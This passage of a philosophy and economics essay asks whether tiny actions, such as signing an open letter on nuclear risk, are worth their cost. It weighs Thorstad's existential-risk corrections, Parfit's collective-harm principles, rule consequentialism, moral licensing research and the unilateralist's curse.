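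If an action instead removes a fixed amount of probability, Δp, it adds Δp × v ÷ r. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is then worth 100 times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%. People usually argue the opposite, citing high estimates of the risk to show that reducing it is enormously important. Their argument may still hold if a high risk is easier to reduce.

Thorstad tries several more generous assumptions. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth four and a half centuries. An action that cut the risk by 10% in every future century would be worth five-ninths of a century. The value becomes vast only when the risk is low. For example, if the risk is 0.2% and value grows with the square of time, a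 10% cut is worth almost 50,000 centuries.

### Three corrections to published estimates

In a second paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) examines figures that other people have published. He begins with cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once over a long period. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives assumes a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, and he treats a reduction of 10^-8 in existential risk as a 10^-8 chance of securing all those lives. But for humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million. Many of the people most worried about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% for this century, which is around 100,000 times higher. People today may be able to lower the risk in this century and perhaps the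 next few, but they have little influence over the millions that follow.

Thorstad next corrects for background risk, the risk from every catastrophe that an action does nothing to prevent. If someone stops a pandemic from ending humanity this century, a nuclear war may still end it in the next. Thorstad recalculates an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who proposed the $250 billion biosecurity programme that Tarsney and Kosonen use in their examples. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that the programme would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, and that without such a catastrophe 10 billion people would live on Earth for a million years, a total of 10^16 years of life. They estimated the starting risk in three ways, one of which gave between 0.5 and 1.4 catastrophes per 10,000 centuries. The table applies Thorstad's corrections to the version that uses this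 range, for two levels of total existential risk per century.

| Cost per year of life saved | Total risk 20% | Total risk 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | $18 to $50 | $18 to $50 |
| Background risk included | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 |
| Programme also lowers the risk in this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities. The published estimate is well below that. With both corrections, the programme costs at least 18 times as much per year of life as the charities, even if the total risk is only 1%. It could still be good public policy, since many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars.

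Thorstad's remaining correction concerns population size. Estimates of future lives often start from the number of people a planet could support, but the actual population also depends on how many children people want. The average woman worldwide had more than five children in 1965 and has about 2.3 now, and the figure is below two in most rich countries. He reports a projection by the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. At most 20 to 30 billion more people would then ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

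That is a projection of current trends over many centuries, and Thorstad accepts that it may be wrong. But fertility wouldn't have to stay low forever to make the larger estimates too high, because they assume that the population stays close to the maximum. With 30 billion lives at stake, reducing the risk by 10^-13 saves 0.003 lives in expectation.

### Will the danger pass?

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk will not stay constant. Ord and others believe that humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which people have acquired the means to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control them. They expect that if people survive long enough to learn, the risk will fall and stay low.

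Thorstad adds this to the model. Suppose the risk is r per century for N centuries, including this one, and much lower afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f still adds f × r to the chance of surviving it. Humanity must then survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries to reach the safe period. Writing S for the value of a safe future, the action adds about

f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S,

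plus a little for the dangerous centuries themselves, which is never more than f × v. The table gives the total value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries of human life, if the risk is 20% during the dangerous period.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
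| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The stakes are very large only if the danger is short and followed by great safety. Thorstad compares a person facing a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person facing the same chance every day for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she might do better to enjoy the days she has.

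The signatory of the nuclear letter later raised a related doubt. He argued that preventing extinction before 2050 makes some slightly longer futures more likely, including one in which the last person dies in 2050 instead of 2049, but need not make a billion-year future more likely by the same amount. A commenter replied with the example of a healthy 22-year-old stranded on a desert island, who can reach safety only by spending a dangerous week on a raft. If she survives the week, she will probably live for decades. Whether humanity is in her position depends on what happens to the risk of extinction after 2050.

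Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting a fall in risk too weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks they say too little about how that would cut the risk a thousandfold or more, as their case requires. His example is greater international unity. A country with 5% of the world's population that joined a united world would have twenty times as many people to protect, and so at most about twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk. For India or China, each with more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold.

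Others hope that settling space would prevent any single disaster from reaching everyone. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, but the risk from natural causes such as asteroids at only 1 in 10,000. Most of the total comes from human-made dangers, such as an engineered pandemic or a hostile artificial intelligence, and Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would protect much against these.

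Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people become richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, while most people who think the risk is high blame new technology. The result also requires societies to spend the optimal amount on safety, but in practice each country would prefer to leave the expense to others.

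These are reasons to doubt that the risk will fall far and soon, but they don't establish that it will stay at 20% for thousands of years. Thorstad also leaves aside one of the main opposing arguments, that advanced artificial intelligence could end the dangerous period by giving humanity much better ways to manage risks.

### A small chance of a vast future

Ord replied in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He agreed that humanity can last a billion years only if the risk becomes extremely low, but said nobody claims that a single action today would make it so. The action has to get humanity through the present danger, and there has to be some chance that the risk later falls for other reasons. Ord thought a one in a million chance would be enough for Bostrom's argument, and his own estimate was much higher.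 He noted that the nautilus has survived for about 500 million years. If humanity has even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long, its expected survival is more than the million years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

Tarsney makes the same reply. He thinks it would be overconfident to give the time of perils a probability below 0.1%. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is one in six in this century and the next, and one in a million per century after that. Suppose also that each century contains 14 billion lives, roughly the number for a population of 11 billion with a life expectancy of 80 years. A reduction of 10^-13 in this century's risk then saves about 1,200 lives in expectation. Someone who assigns this scenario a probability of only 0.1% should still count 1.2 expected lives saved, about 140 times as many as in the simple model.

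The small probability must be the probability that risk is high now and will be low later. A chance that risk has always been low doesn't help if the action cuts risk by a fixed fraction f, because in the simple model such a cut is worth f × v at any constant level of risk.

A probability of 0.1% is not especially small, so this version of the reply doesn't depend on fanaticism. Tarsney's more extreme version does, because he gives a probability of one in a billion billion to a future with 10^52 lives, mostly digital, and still gets 10^34 lives in expectation. Ord suggested that it may be better to criticize the use of expected value. He wrote that estimates like Bostrom's could be right as averages, but that most of their size comes from very unlikely futures, and people may have good reason not to compare options by such averages.

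Ord also objected to the word "mistakes" in Thorstad's title, which alludes to Parfit's list of mistakes in moral mathematics. Parfit was criticising how people do the calculation. Thorstad accepts his opponents' method, which is to calculate an expected value over everyone who will ever live, but disputes their assumptions about future risk and population. Ord called these differences in modelling assumptions and found some of Thorstad's assumptions more misleading than those Thorstad criticised.

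Ord seems right about the label, since assuming a million years is not an error of arithmetic and may have been meant as an average over many possible futures. But changing the label doesn't make the assumption any safer. Ord wrote that it would be "more contentious" to assume that risk stays high, and he was asked why. The dispute depends mainly on the answer. People have had nuclear weapons for about eighty years, which is very little evidence about the next 100,000 years.

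### Pulling an estimate towards a prior

Someone who has settled on a value for the future still has to decide how far to trust the final estimate. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, addressed this in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). In his approach, before seeing the estimate, a donor forms a prior, which is her view of how much good actions usually do. The rougher the estimate, the less she adjusts her prior towards it.

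Suppose her prior is a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, in whatever units she uses for value. A careful study estimates that an action is worth 10, with an error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The prior and the study are equally precise, so her new estimate is halfway between them, at 5. If the study's error instead has a standard deviation of 10, the study gets a weight of only 1 in 101, and her new estimate is about 0.1. If she starts from a guess of 1,000 with an error as large as the guess, her new estimate is about 0.001. In general, an estimate of X with an error as large as itself becomes X ÷ (X² + 1). When X is above 1, a larger estimate therefore gives a smaller value after the adjustment. Karnofsky applied this to Pascal's mugger, arguing that the more the mugger promises, the less reason his victim has to pay.

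The best reply is that this result comes from the shape of the prior. On a bell curve, an action 1,000 standard deviations above the average is practically impossible, so no rough estimate could persuade the donor that she had found one. The real world seems to contain more extreme cases than a bell curve predicts. Tarsney notes that a few of the health and social programmes that have been studied are vastly more cost-effective than the typical one. He also mentions the plant scientist Norman Borlaug, whose work on crop yields may have saved more than a billion people from starvation.

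Suppose the donor instead puts her bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, where the typical action is worth 1 and about one in six is worth more than 10. An estimate of 1,000 that could easily be ten times too high or too low then has an adjusted expected value of about 120. An equally rough estimate of a million adjusts to about 3,800. Both estimates shrink a great deal, but the larger one is still larger after the adjustment.

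Even so, the donor has to choose a prior, and there are no past successes in reducing existential risk to base it on. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) criticizes treating such adjustments as the cure for the "optimizer's curse", the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be one whose value somebody has overestimated. The nuclear letter may well be an example, since its signatory singled it out as the most cost-effective thing he had done that week. He has reason to lower his estimate even if nobody can tell him by how much.

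### Three values for the same signature

How far he can lower it depends on what is at stake. The arithmetic below, which does not come from the sources, takes his reduction of 10^-13 as given and values a life at $3,500 and his minute at 50 cents, as before. For the simple model, it uses Ord's total risk of one in six per century and 14 billion lives per century. Surviving this century is then worth v ÷ r, or six centuries containing 84 billion lives. The last column gives the cost per life of the $250 billion biosecurity programme, using Tarsney's assumptions that the total risk is 1% and that biotechnology accounts for a tenth of it.

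| What is at stake | Lives saved by a signature | Worth ÷ cost of a signature | Cost per life of biosecurity programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 billion people now alive | 0.0008 | 5.6 | $3 million |
| The future in the simple model | 0.008 | 59 | $18,000 |
| 10^17 future lives | 10,000 | 70 million | 25 cents |

The $18,000 figure would be the same at any constant level of risk, because the programme cuts the total risk by a thousandth. In the simple model, that cut is worth a thousandth of a century, or 14 million lives.

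The signature passes in all three rows. Thorstad says that cutting this century's risk by a trillionth may do less good than lifting several people out of poverty. The signature cuts it by a little over half a trillionth, so it may well do less good than that too. But lifting several people out of poverty takes far more than the minute it takes to sign.

Only in the last row does the biosecurity programme save a life for less than the $3,500 it costs with vitamin A. A government that values a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars would still fund the programme at $18,000 per life. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible would not, unless she gives some weight to a much longer future, so she has to take a view on whether the danger will pass. The signatory doesn't have to, as long as his guess about the letter is no more than 5.6 times too high.

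## The view that the rule, not the single act, should be judged

In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the German economics minister Robert Habeck asked companies and households to use less gas, saying that every kilowatt hour saved would help. Critics answered that households used little gas compared with industry, and that one person's saving was too small to matter. *Doing Wrong with Others* (Baum 2025) begins with this dispute. Most people agreed that Germany had to use less gas, but the critics doubted that this gave any one person a reason to turn down the heating.

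Baum asks whether people who each do what is morally right will always bring about the best result they could achieve together. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, long assumed that they will. But the assumption is false if a group can do badly even when each member does the best act available to her. Some philosophers conclude that we should judge what the group does, or the rule it follows, instead of each act on its own.

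### Acts that together do harm

Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Anyone who judges each shot only by the difference it made has to say that neither gunman harmed him, because he would have died without that shot.

Parfit thought this absurd. The second mistake he lists in moral mathematics is to assume that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that act matter. He proposed that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, and that someone can have a duty to do an act that benefits nobody because it is one of a set that together benefits people.

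This principle needs a way to decide who belongs to the group. The man would also have lived if the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire is not one of the killers. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

Parfit also limited the principle. He says that someone who arrives with another pint has no reason to pour it in if the water-cart for the wounded men is already full. The fuller versions of his principle also apply only when each person believes that enough others will act. So the principle gives a person no reason to sign a letter if she believes it already has more signatures than it needs, or if she expects it to get too few.

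Klosko (1990), in *Parfit's Moral Arithmetic and the Obligation to Obey the Law*, doubts that the gunmen example shows much about ordinary duties. He accepts Parfit's argument for voting, because a single vote can swing an election. But he imagines a taxpayer called Greene, who owes a few thousand dollars towards a budget of more than a trillion. The money would apparently do more good if Greene spent it on his family or a good cause. Each gunman's bullet could have killed the man by itself, but Greene's tax alone could not pay for an army, and one car could not pollute a city. Klosko says that the example supports only a narrower principle, about acts that are each enough to cause the harm.

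Klosko also criticises Parfit's argument about the torturers who each add an imperceptible amount of pain. Parfit's principle applies if the victims suffer most when all the torturers act. Klosko replies that this assumes each torturer adds to the suffering, which Parfit has to show.

Klosko is right that the gunmen are a poor model for taxpayers, but he is less convincing when he says that someone who crosses a lawn has no chance of causing visible damage. He grants that a certain number of crossings will take the lawn from one stage of wear to the next, so a walker who doesn't know how many people have already crossed has some chance of making the crossing that reaches that number.

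Klosko holds that Greene's refusal to pay would be unfair, however little difference his money makes. But fairness gives people a reason to sign a petition only if others are already bearing a burden to produce a benefit that everyone shares.

Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, asks what makes an act part of a set of acts that together cause harm. Ben Eggleston had argued that Parfit's principle commits him to saying that merely taking part can make an act wrong. Petersson disagrees. On his reading, when two people shoot a man, each shot is wrong because it tends to cause his death, meaning that it starts a process that will kill him unless the other bullet does so first. He compares this with a person who eats bad salmon and then has a brain haemorrhage that kills him just when the poison would have. The salmon and the haemorrhage were both bad for him, although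 neither took part in anything and removing only one would not have saved him.

Petersson applies this to the collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland. Overfishing may have been so heavy that the cod would have vanished just as quickly with any one boat gone. The fishermen need not have had a common plan or belonged to the same organisation. The only reason to count a particular skipper among those responsible is that his fishing tended to use up the cod. By the same reasoning, a superfluous signature might still matter if it tends to influence a government, but merely being on the list is not enough. Petersson doesn't say how to weigh such a tendency against an act's other effects, so we can't use this account to judge whether a signature is worth a minute.

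Parfit (1988) gave up the principle in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, saying that the mistake was his own and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He argued that, in practice, whether each gunman acts wrongly depends on what he has reason to believe. A gunman who doesn't know about the other expects his shot to kill, so he acts wrongly by the ordinary calculation of expected harm. If the two agreed to shoot, each made the death more likely by agreeing. A firing squad is harder to explain, because each member may be certain that the others will shoot. No single shot then adds any expected harm, and Parfit could say only that the members' motives might deserve blame.

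Parfit also had a new argument against appealing to the group. A torturer's nephew visits on a day when nobody else is at work. If he presses a button, many victims will each feel imperceptibly more pain. The machines are already half primed, and his uncle says lightning primed them. If this is true, the nephew acts alone. If the uncle is lying and other torturers primed them, the nephew joins a group that together causes severe pain. Pressing the button has the same effect on the victims in both cases, and Parfit thought the moral objection to it was the same too. If he is right, membership of the group can't be what makes the act wrong.

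Parfit still believed that thinking about the group could help people. A driver in Los Angeles who doesn't repair her car's exhaust filter may care little about doing trivial harm to each of many strangers. She may care more if she remembers that drivers like her may together be killing people with weak lungs.

### A worse outcome that nobody can improve alone

Groups can also do badly because their members fail to co-ordinate. The table below gives numbers for an example that Parfit takes from the philosopher Donald Regan. Two lifeboat crews can each go to the north or the south of an island. Six people are stranded in the north and ten in the south, and each rescue needs both crews.

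| | Second crew goes north | Second crew goes south |
|---|---|---|
| First crew goes north | 6 saved | 0 saved |
| First crew goes south | 0 saved | 10 saved |

Suppose both crews go north and save six people. If either crew had gone south alone, they would have saved nobody, so each did the best it could given what the other did. But if both had gone south, they would have saved four more people.

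A rule requiring everyone to do their part in the best possible plan would send both crews south. But it would also send the first crew south when the second had already gone north, and they would save nobody.

Regan wanted a theory that would always produce the best possible outcome, however many people followed it. His co-operative theory tells each person to find out who else is willing to co-operate and do her part in the best plan for that group, given what people outside it will do. Two willing crews therefore go south, but if one crew insists on going north, a willing crew goes north too. Parfit reports that the theory is extremely complicated, and that Regan admitted it could not fully explain how people manage to co-operate.

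Parfit thought the theory unnecessary because we can say that each crew acted rightly although the two together acted wrongly, just as people who are each weak may be strong together. In practice, each crew has to predict what the other will do. If the chance that the other crew goes south is p, going south saves 10p people on average and going north saves 6(1 − p). A crew should therefore go south if p is above 37.5%. Both crews know that more people can be saved in the south, so p is probably much higher than that.

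The best outcome isn't always the easiest to co-ordinate on. In another of Parfit's examples, two rescuers who can't communicate have three plans to choose from. They will save nine people if they both choose the first, ten if they both choose the second or both choose the third, and nobody if they choose different plans. Parfit says the first is the obvious choice because it is the only one that stands out. If the rescuers picked at random between the other two, they would save only five people on average.

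People who try to predict one another can still go wrong. If a joker convinces each crew that the other is going north, both will go north, when they would have done better to follow a rule of always going south. Parfit accepted this, but thought that people who ignored evidence about one another would lose more often than they gained. Baum proposes a version of consequentialism for several agents that leads them to the best joint result in many cases. But he argues that the best joint result can't be guaranteed in some other cases, and that consequentialists can accept this.

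Open letters can create the same problem as the two lifeboats. Suppose a letter needs 10,000 names to have any effect and has 998. One more name would achieve nothing, but another 9,002 would achieve a great deal. If signing took no time, people would lose nothing by signing in the hope that others would follow. But it takes a minute, so unless enough others sign, each new signatory makes things slightly worse. Parfit makes the same point about voting when too few people vote to secure the right result.

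### Choosing the code first

Rule consequentialists judge acts by rules. As Chappell puts it, we should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. In Brad Hooker's version, the best code of rules is the one with the best expected results if nearly everyone accepted it, counting the burden of teaching it. An act is wrong if that code forbids it. Someone deciding whether to sign a letter therefore has to ask what the code requires, and doesn't need to estimate the effect of her own signature.

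Judging the rule doesn't automatically make tiny effects more worthwhile. On the original estimate for the nuclear letter, a signature is worth $2.80 and takes 50 cents' worth of the signer's time. If a rule produces a million such signatures, they are worth $2.8 million and take $500,000 worth of time, so the ratio of benefit to cost is still 5.6. The cost of teaching the rule lowers that ratio. Judging the rule is more likely to change the verdict when the benefit isn't proportional to the number of people who act, as with the lifeboats. A rule may also help when people would otherwise ignore their own small chances of making a difference, the problem Kosonen's Collective Difference-Making addresses.

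A closely related test asks what would happen if everyone did the same. The philosopher David Lyons argued in 1965 that this test gives the same verdicts as judging each act separately, once "the same" covers every circumstance that affects the results, including what other people are doing.

One of Klosko's examples shows how this might happen. A patch of grass survives if two people cross it at the same time, but dies if three do. "Keep off the grass" therefore seems a good rule. But if three people are crossing anyway, a fourth does no further damage and saves some time. "Keep off the grass unless three others are crossing" then seems a better rule. If we keep adding exceptions wherever breaking the rule would do more good, the final rule seems to allow exactly the acts we would allow if we judged each one separately.

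Klosko rejects Lyons's argument and cites several critics of it. The lawn example suggests one reason to doubt it. If four people cross together, each can truthfully say that the grass would have died even if he had stayed off, so none of them is at fault if each act is judged separately. But the grass would have lived if all four had stayed off, so there is a reason against crossing if we ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The new rule also protects the grass less well than it seemed to. If all four cross, each has three others crossing with him, so they all obey the rule and the grass still dies.

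Hooker can give a further answer, because his version takes into account the time and effort needed to teach the code. People would find a long list of exceptions hard to learn, and would be tempted to decide that an exception covered whatever they wanted to do. The best code to teach may therefore be fairly simple, even if a perfectly informed person could improve on it in some cases.

Following a simple rule will sometimes do harm, and critics call following it anyway "rule worship". If the rule matters only because of its good results, they ask, why follow it when the results are bad? The objection is especially serious when other people don't comply. Klosko's example is public protest against a regime like Nazi Germany. If nearly everyone protested, the benefits could be enormous, but a lone protester would probably suffer terribly and change nothing. A code chosen because it would work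 well if nearly everyone accepted it might still require her to protest.

Rule consequentialists can reply that a good code would allow for this. Hooker's code includes a rule about preventing disasters, which can override other rules. A code could also excuse people from large sacrifices that would achieve nothing because others won't join in. But each such exception makes following the code more like judging acts one by one, as Lyons's argument would suggest. Rule consequentialists can stop adding exceptions when they become too hard to learn or too easy to abuse. They must then accept that following the code will sometimes have worse results than breaking it.

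### Three questions with different answers

People often confuse three questions about small contributions: whether it would be good if everyone made them, whether an individual should make one, and whether there should be a norm of making them.

Parfit shows how the best act and the best rule can differ for someone who cares only about her own interests. She may do best by breaking a promise or leaving others to pay for something she uses. But if she could choose what schools taught everyone, she would choose some version of morality, because she gains when other people keep their promises and pay their share.

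The answers can also differ for people who care about everyone equally. Klosko describes a city that limits dishwashing during a drought. In a smaller version with invented numbers, a town has 10,000 households, and its reservoir will last until the rains if at least 6,000 of them save water. Saving water causes each household $20 worth of inconvenience, while a dry reservoir causes each household $200 worth of harm. If everyone saves water, the total inconvenience is $200,000, which is much better than the $2 million of harm if nobody does.

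The other two answers depend on how many households save water with and without a norm. The table assumes that residents know these numbers.

| Saving without a norm | Saving with a norm | Is it better if all save than if none do? | Should one more household save? | Should the norm exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 7,000 | 9,000 | Yes | No | No |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | Yes | No | No |

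In every row, one more household makes no difference to the reservoir, with or without the norm. In the first row, the norm leads another 4,000 households to save water, which is enough to prevent the $2 million of harm. They bear $80,000 of inconvenience, so the norm is worthwhile unless it costs more than $1.92 million to maintain. In the second row, the town was already safe, and in the third it runs out of water anyway. In each case, the norm leads 2,000 households to bear $40,000 of inconvenience without preventing any harm.

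Residents may have a reason to save water if they don't know what others will do. If a resident thinks every possible number of other savers is equally likely, as in Hedden's argument, saving water gives her household a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing $2 million of harm. The expected value is $200, ten times what saving costs her.

Sometimes one person should act even though it would be bad if everyone did. A doctor may be right to leave her hospital to help at a train crash, but a norm requiring every doctor there to go would be bad, because the patients would have nobody to treat them.

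In the first row, the town needs a norm that no household has a reason to follow. A resident who knows that 8,000 others are saving water is right that her own effort will achieve nothing, but if every resident reasoned this way, the norm would collapse and the reservoir would run dry. She can be less sure that her effort is useless if others start to reason as she does, because the number of savers may fall to just below 6,000, where one more household would make the difference. Some of her neighbours may also stop saving water if they notice that she has stopped.

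## Whether a cheap action has hidden costs or does harm

The commenter who doubted the estimate for the nuclear letter also thought the letter might make nuclear war more likely, in which case it would be bad for many people to sign it. The signatory replied that the Future of Life Institute's work on the letter would then be harmful in expectation, but that he expected it to do good.

His reply depends on trusting the institute, and it doesn't say how sure he should be. Suppose the letter either lowers the risk by Δ or backfires and raises it by the same amount, and p is the probability that it lowers it. The expected reduction is

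p × Δ − (1 − p) × Δ = (2p − 1) × Δ.

If p is 0.51, the expected benefit is only 2% of Δ. The signature is then worth less than 6 cents instead of $2.80, while the minute it takes to sign is worth 50 cents. Signing is worth the minute only if the signatory is at least 59% sure that the letter helps.

A letter that condemns threats of first use could backfire by weakening a threat that was deterring an attack. It could also encourage the government making the threats by showing how many people the threats had frightened. The harm could be larger than the benefit. If the letter had a 90% chance of lowering the risk by Δ and a 10% chance of raising it by 10Δ, it would raise the risk by 0.1Δ on average.

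As the stakes rise, the direction of an action's effect matters more relative to its size. With 10^16 future lives at stake, the original estimate made a signature worth seven million times as much as the minute it takes. Signing would then be worth the minute even if p, the probability that it helps rather than harms, exceeded 50% by only one in ten million. But if p were below 50% by the same amount, the expected harm from signing would be greater than the value of the minute.

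### Time, attention and credibility

Signing a letter can take more of the signatory's time than the minute he notices. If signing puts him on a mailing list and he spends 20 seconds a week on its messages, he loses 17 minutes in a year. At 50 cents a minute, that comes to $8.67, about three times the $2.80 that the signature is worth when only people now alive count. Someone who reads six letters, at a minute each, to find one worth signing has spent $3.00 worth of time, which is also more than the signature is worth.

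Lost credibility is harder to estimate. A legislator's office may take a biologist's warnings seriously twice a year and skim the rest. If she uses one of those occasions on a letter that changes almost nothing, she may be ignored when she has something important to report. An unknown signatory has little credibility to lose, but his name probably adds little to the letter. The commenter asked why the estimate depended on how many people signed and not on who they were. A famous scientist's signature could have as much influence as thousands of ordinary ones, but she also has more credibility to lose by signing carelessly.

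### Crowding out larger measures

A cheap action can also do harm by making a more effective one seem unnecessary. In six experiments published in 2019, three behavioural scientists tested this using a carbon tax of $40 per ton and a "nudge" that would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. The nudge costs people almost nothing, but it would cut emissions far less than the tax.

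In some of the experiments, half the respondents could choose only whether to introduce the tax, while the other half could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In others, everyone considered both policies, but in a different order. The table gives the share who supported the tax.

| Comparison | People in experiment | Tax alone or first | Nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax alone or with nudge | 201 | 70% | 55% |
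| The same, repeated | 800 | 72% | 63% |
| The same, stressing the tax's cost | (same 800) | 46% | 38% |
| Stressing the tax's cost, new sample | 802 | 45% | 26% |
| The same, with a nudge on pensions | (same 802) | 44% | 44% |
| Tax first or nudge first | 1,208 | 61% | 43% |
| The same, policy-school graduates | 641 | 76% | 59% |
| Tax first or nudge first, new sample | 757 | 70% | 60% |

Each gap of ten points or less could be due to chance on its own, but the pooled environmental comparisons give an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.37. The pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to choose two policies. The policy-school graduates, more than half of whom had held a job in which they influenced public policy, also supported the tax less after considering the nudge.

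The last experiment also tested telling people how little the nudge would achieve, as a remedy. Support for the tax was then 72% even when the nudge came first, and 79% still supported the nudge. An organiser who is honest about how little a letter can do may therefore avoid the problem without losing many signatures.

All these choices were hypothetical, and respondents made them within a single survey. The results make it plausible that a government could use a popular petition or a small programme as an excuse to avoid an expensive treaty, but they don't measure how often that happens. They are also about competing policies, while a person who signs a letter may not think of it as a substitute for anything.

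### What one good deed does to the next

The worry is that individuals who sign a letter will feel they have done their part. Psychologists call it moral licensing when someone who has just done something good becomes more willing to do something bad, or less willing to do another good thing. The opposite pattern is consistency, in which one good deed leads to more.

By the signatory's figures, giving 50 cents to the Long-Term Future Fund lowers existential risk as much as signing does, so even a slight licensing effect would matter. If signing makes a person 0.5 percentage points less likely to give the fund $100, the expected loss of 50 cents cancels the signature's whole benefit, while an equal increase in that likelihood would double the benefit.

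Early research suggested that licensing was common. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) pooled earlier studies and put the effect at 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who had done a good deed would behave worse than about 62% of the comparison group. But published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals were rejecting null results or researchers weren't submitting them. A later reanalysis corrected for this in two ways, and the estimate fell to 0.18 with one and to slightly below zero with the other.

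*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 217 results from 31,242 people. It found a licensing effect of 0.25 standard deviations in studies that measured bad behaviour, such as cheating. It found no reliable licensing in studies that measured whether people did less good, which is the relevant question for the $100 donation.

They did find a consistency effect of 0.44 standard deviations in studies that made a small request for help and then a larger one. In one of these studies, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. Collecting signatures for a letter and later asking the signatories for money is also a small request followed by a larger one, so a letter could increase donations.

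Studies of environmental behaviour have found both harmful and helpful side effects. When one programme persuaded households to use less water, they used more electricity. But Ferguson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more supportive of a campus fund for green projects after researchers had induced them to recycle.

The broadest test so far found little support for licensing. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) chose studies at random from the literature and ran preregistered online replications with samples two and a half times the original size. About three-quarters of the original findings had shown licensing. Of the 25 findings in the replications, two showed licensing (one only marginally), five showed consistency and 18 showed neither. Both environmental studies with a clear result showed consistency.

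Signing a public letter may still lead to moral licensing, for two reasons. First, Donnelly and colleagues cite an earlier claim that good deeds lead to licensing when they require no sacrifice and to consistency when they do, although they add that the conditions for each are poorly understood. Second, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) pooled 115 experiments on 21,770 people and, after correcting for missing null results, found an effect of 0.51 standard deviations among people who were being observed and practically zero among people who weren't. That could explain why online replications find so little licensing. A signature on a published list is visible to everyone, so those replications may understate the risk for public letters.

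None of this research can settle the question for an effect as small as a signature's. If half the signatories would have given $100 anyway, a researcher would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of half a percentage point in that share. The total is about ten times the 31,242 people behind the 217 results that Ferguson and colleagues pooled. The experiments can rule out a large licensing effect in some settings, but an effect too small for them to detect could still outweigh the benefit of signing.

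### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 an Australian grazier called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, saying that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but his decision alone was enough for rabbits to multiply and ruin large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate a danger that arises even when everyone means well. If any member of a group can act alone, the decision depends on whoever rates the action most highly, and that person is likely to have overestimated its value. The danger grows with the number of people who could act.

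In their model, each person estimates the action's value with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the action is harmful by one standard deviation of that error. A single judge approves it only if her error is more than one standard deviation in its favour, which happens 16% of the time. If ten judges make independent errors, the chance that at least one approves is

1 − 0.841^10 ≈ 0.82.

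The table gives the chance that someone goes ahead, for three levels of harm.

| Number of judges | Harmful by 0.5 standard deviations | Harmful by 1 | Harmful by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 90% |

Publishing an open letter fits this model, because one organisation can do it even if nine others have considered and rejected it. A single signature fits less well, since it does little by itself. But a list of names can mislead readers in much the same way, because they see who signed and not who declined. If a letter is harmful by one standard deviation and everyone who approves of it signs, it would collect the nuclear letter's 998 signatures from only about 6,300 readers. So those signatures are weak evidence that the letter helps unless we know how many people read it and refused.

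Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias. One way to follow it is to set a higher bar for acting, with each person asking what the action is probably worth if she is the only one who favours it. In one version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally common, two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and four people only if it is above 1.

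Nearly everyone who thinks an action has any net benefit will do it if it takes only a minute. If it required much more time or money, people who expected only a slight benefit wouldn't bother.

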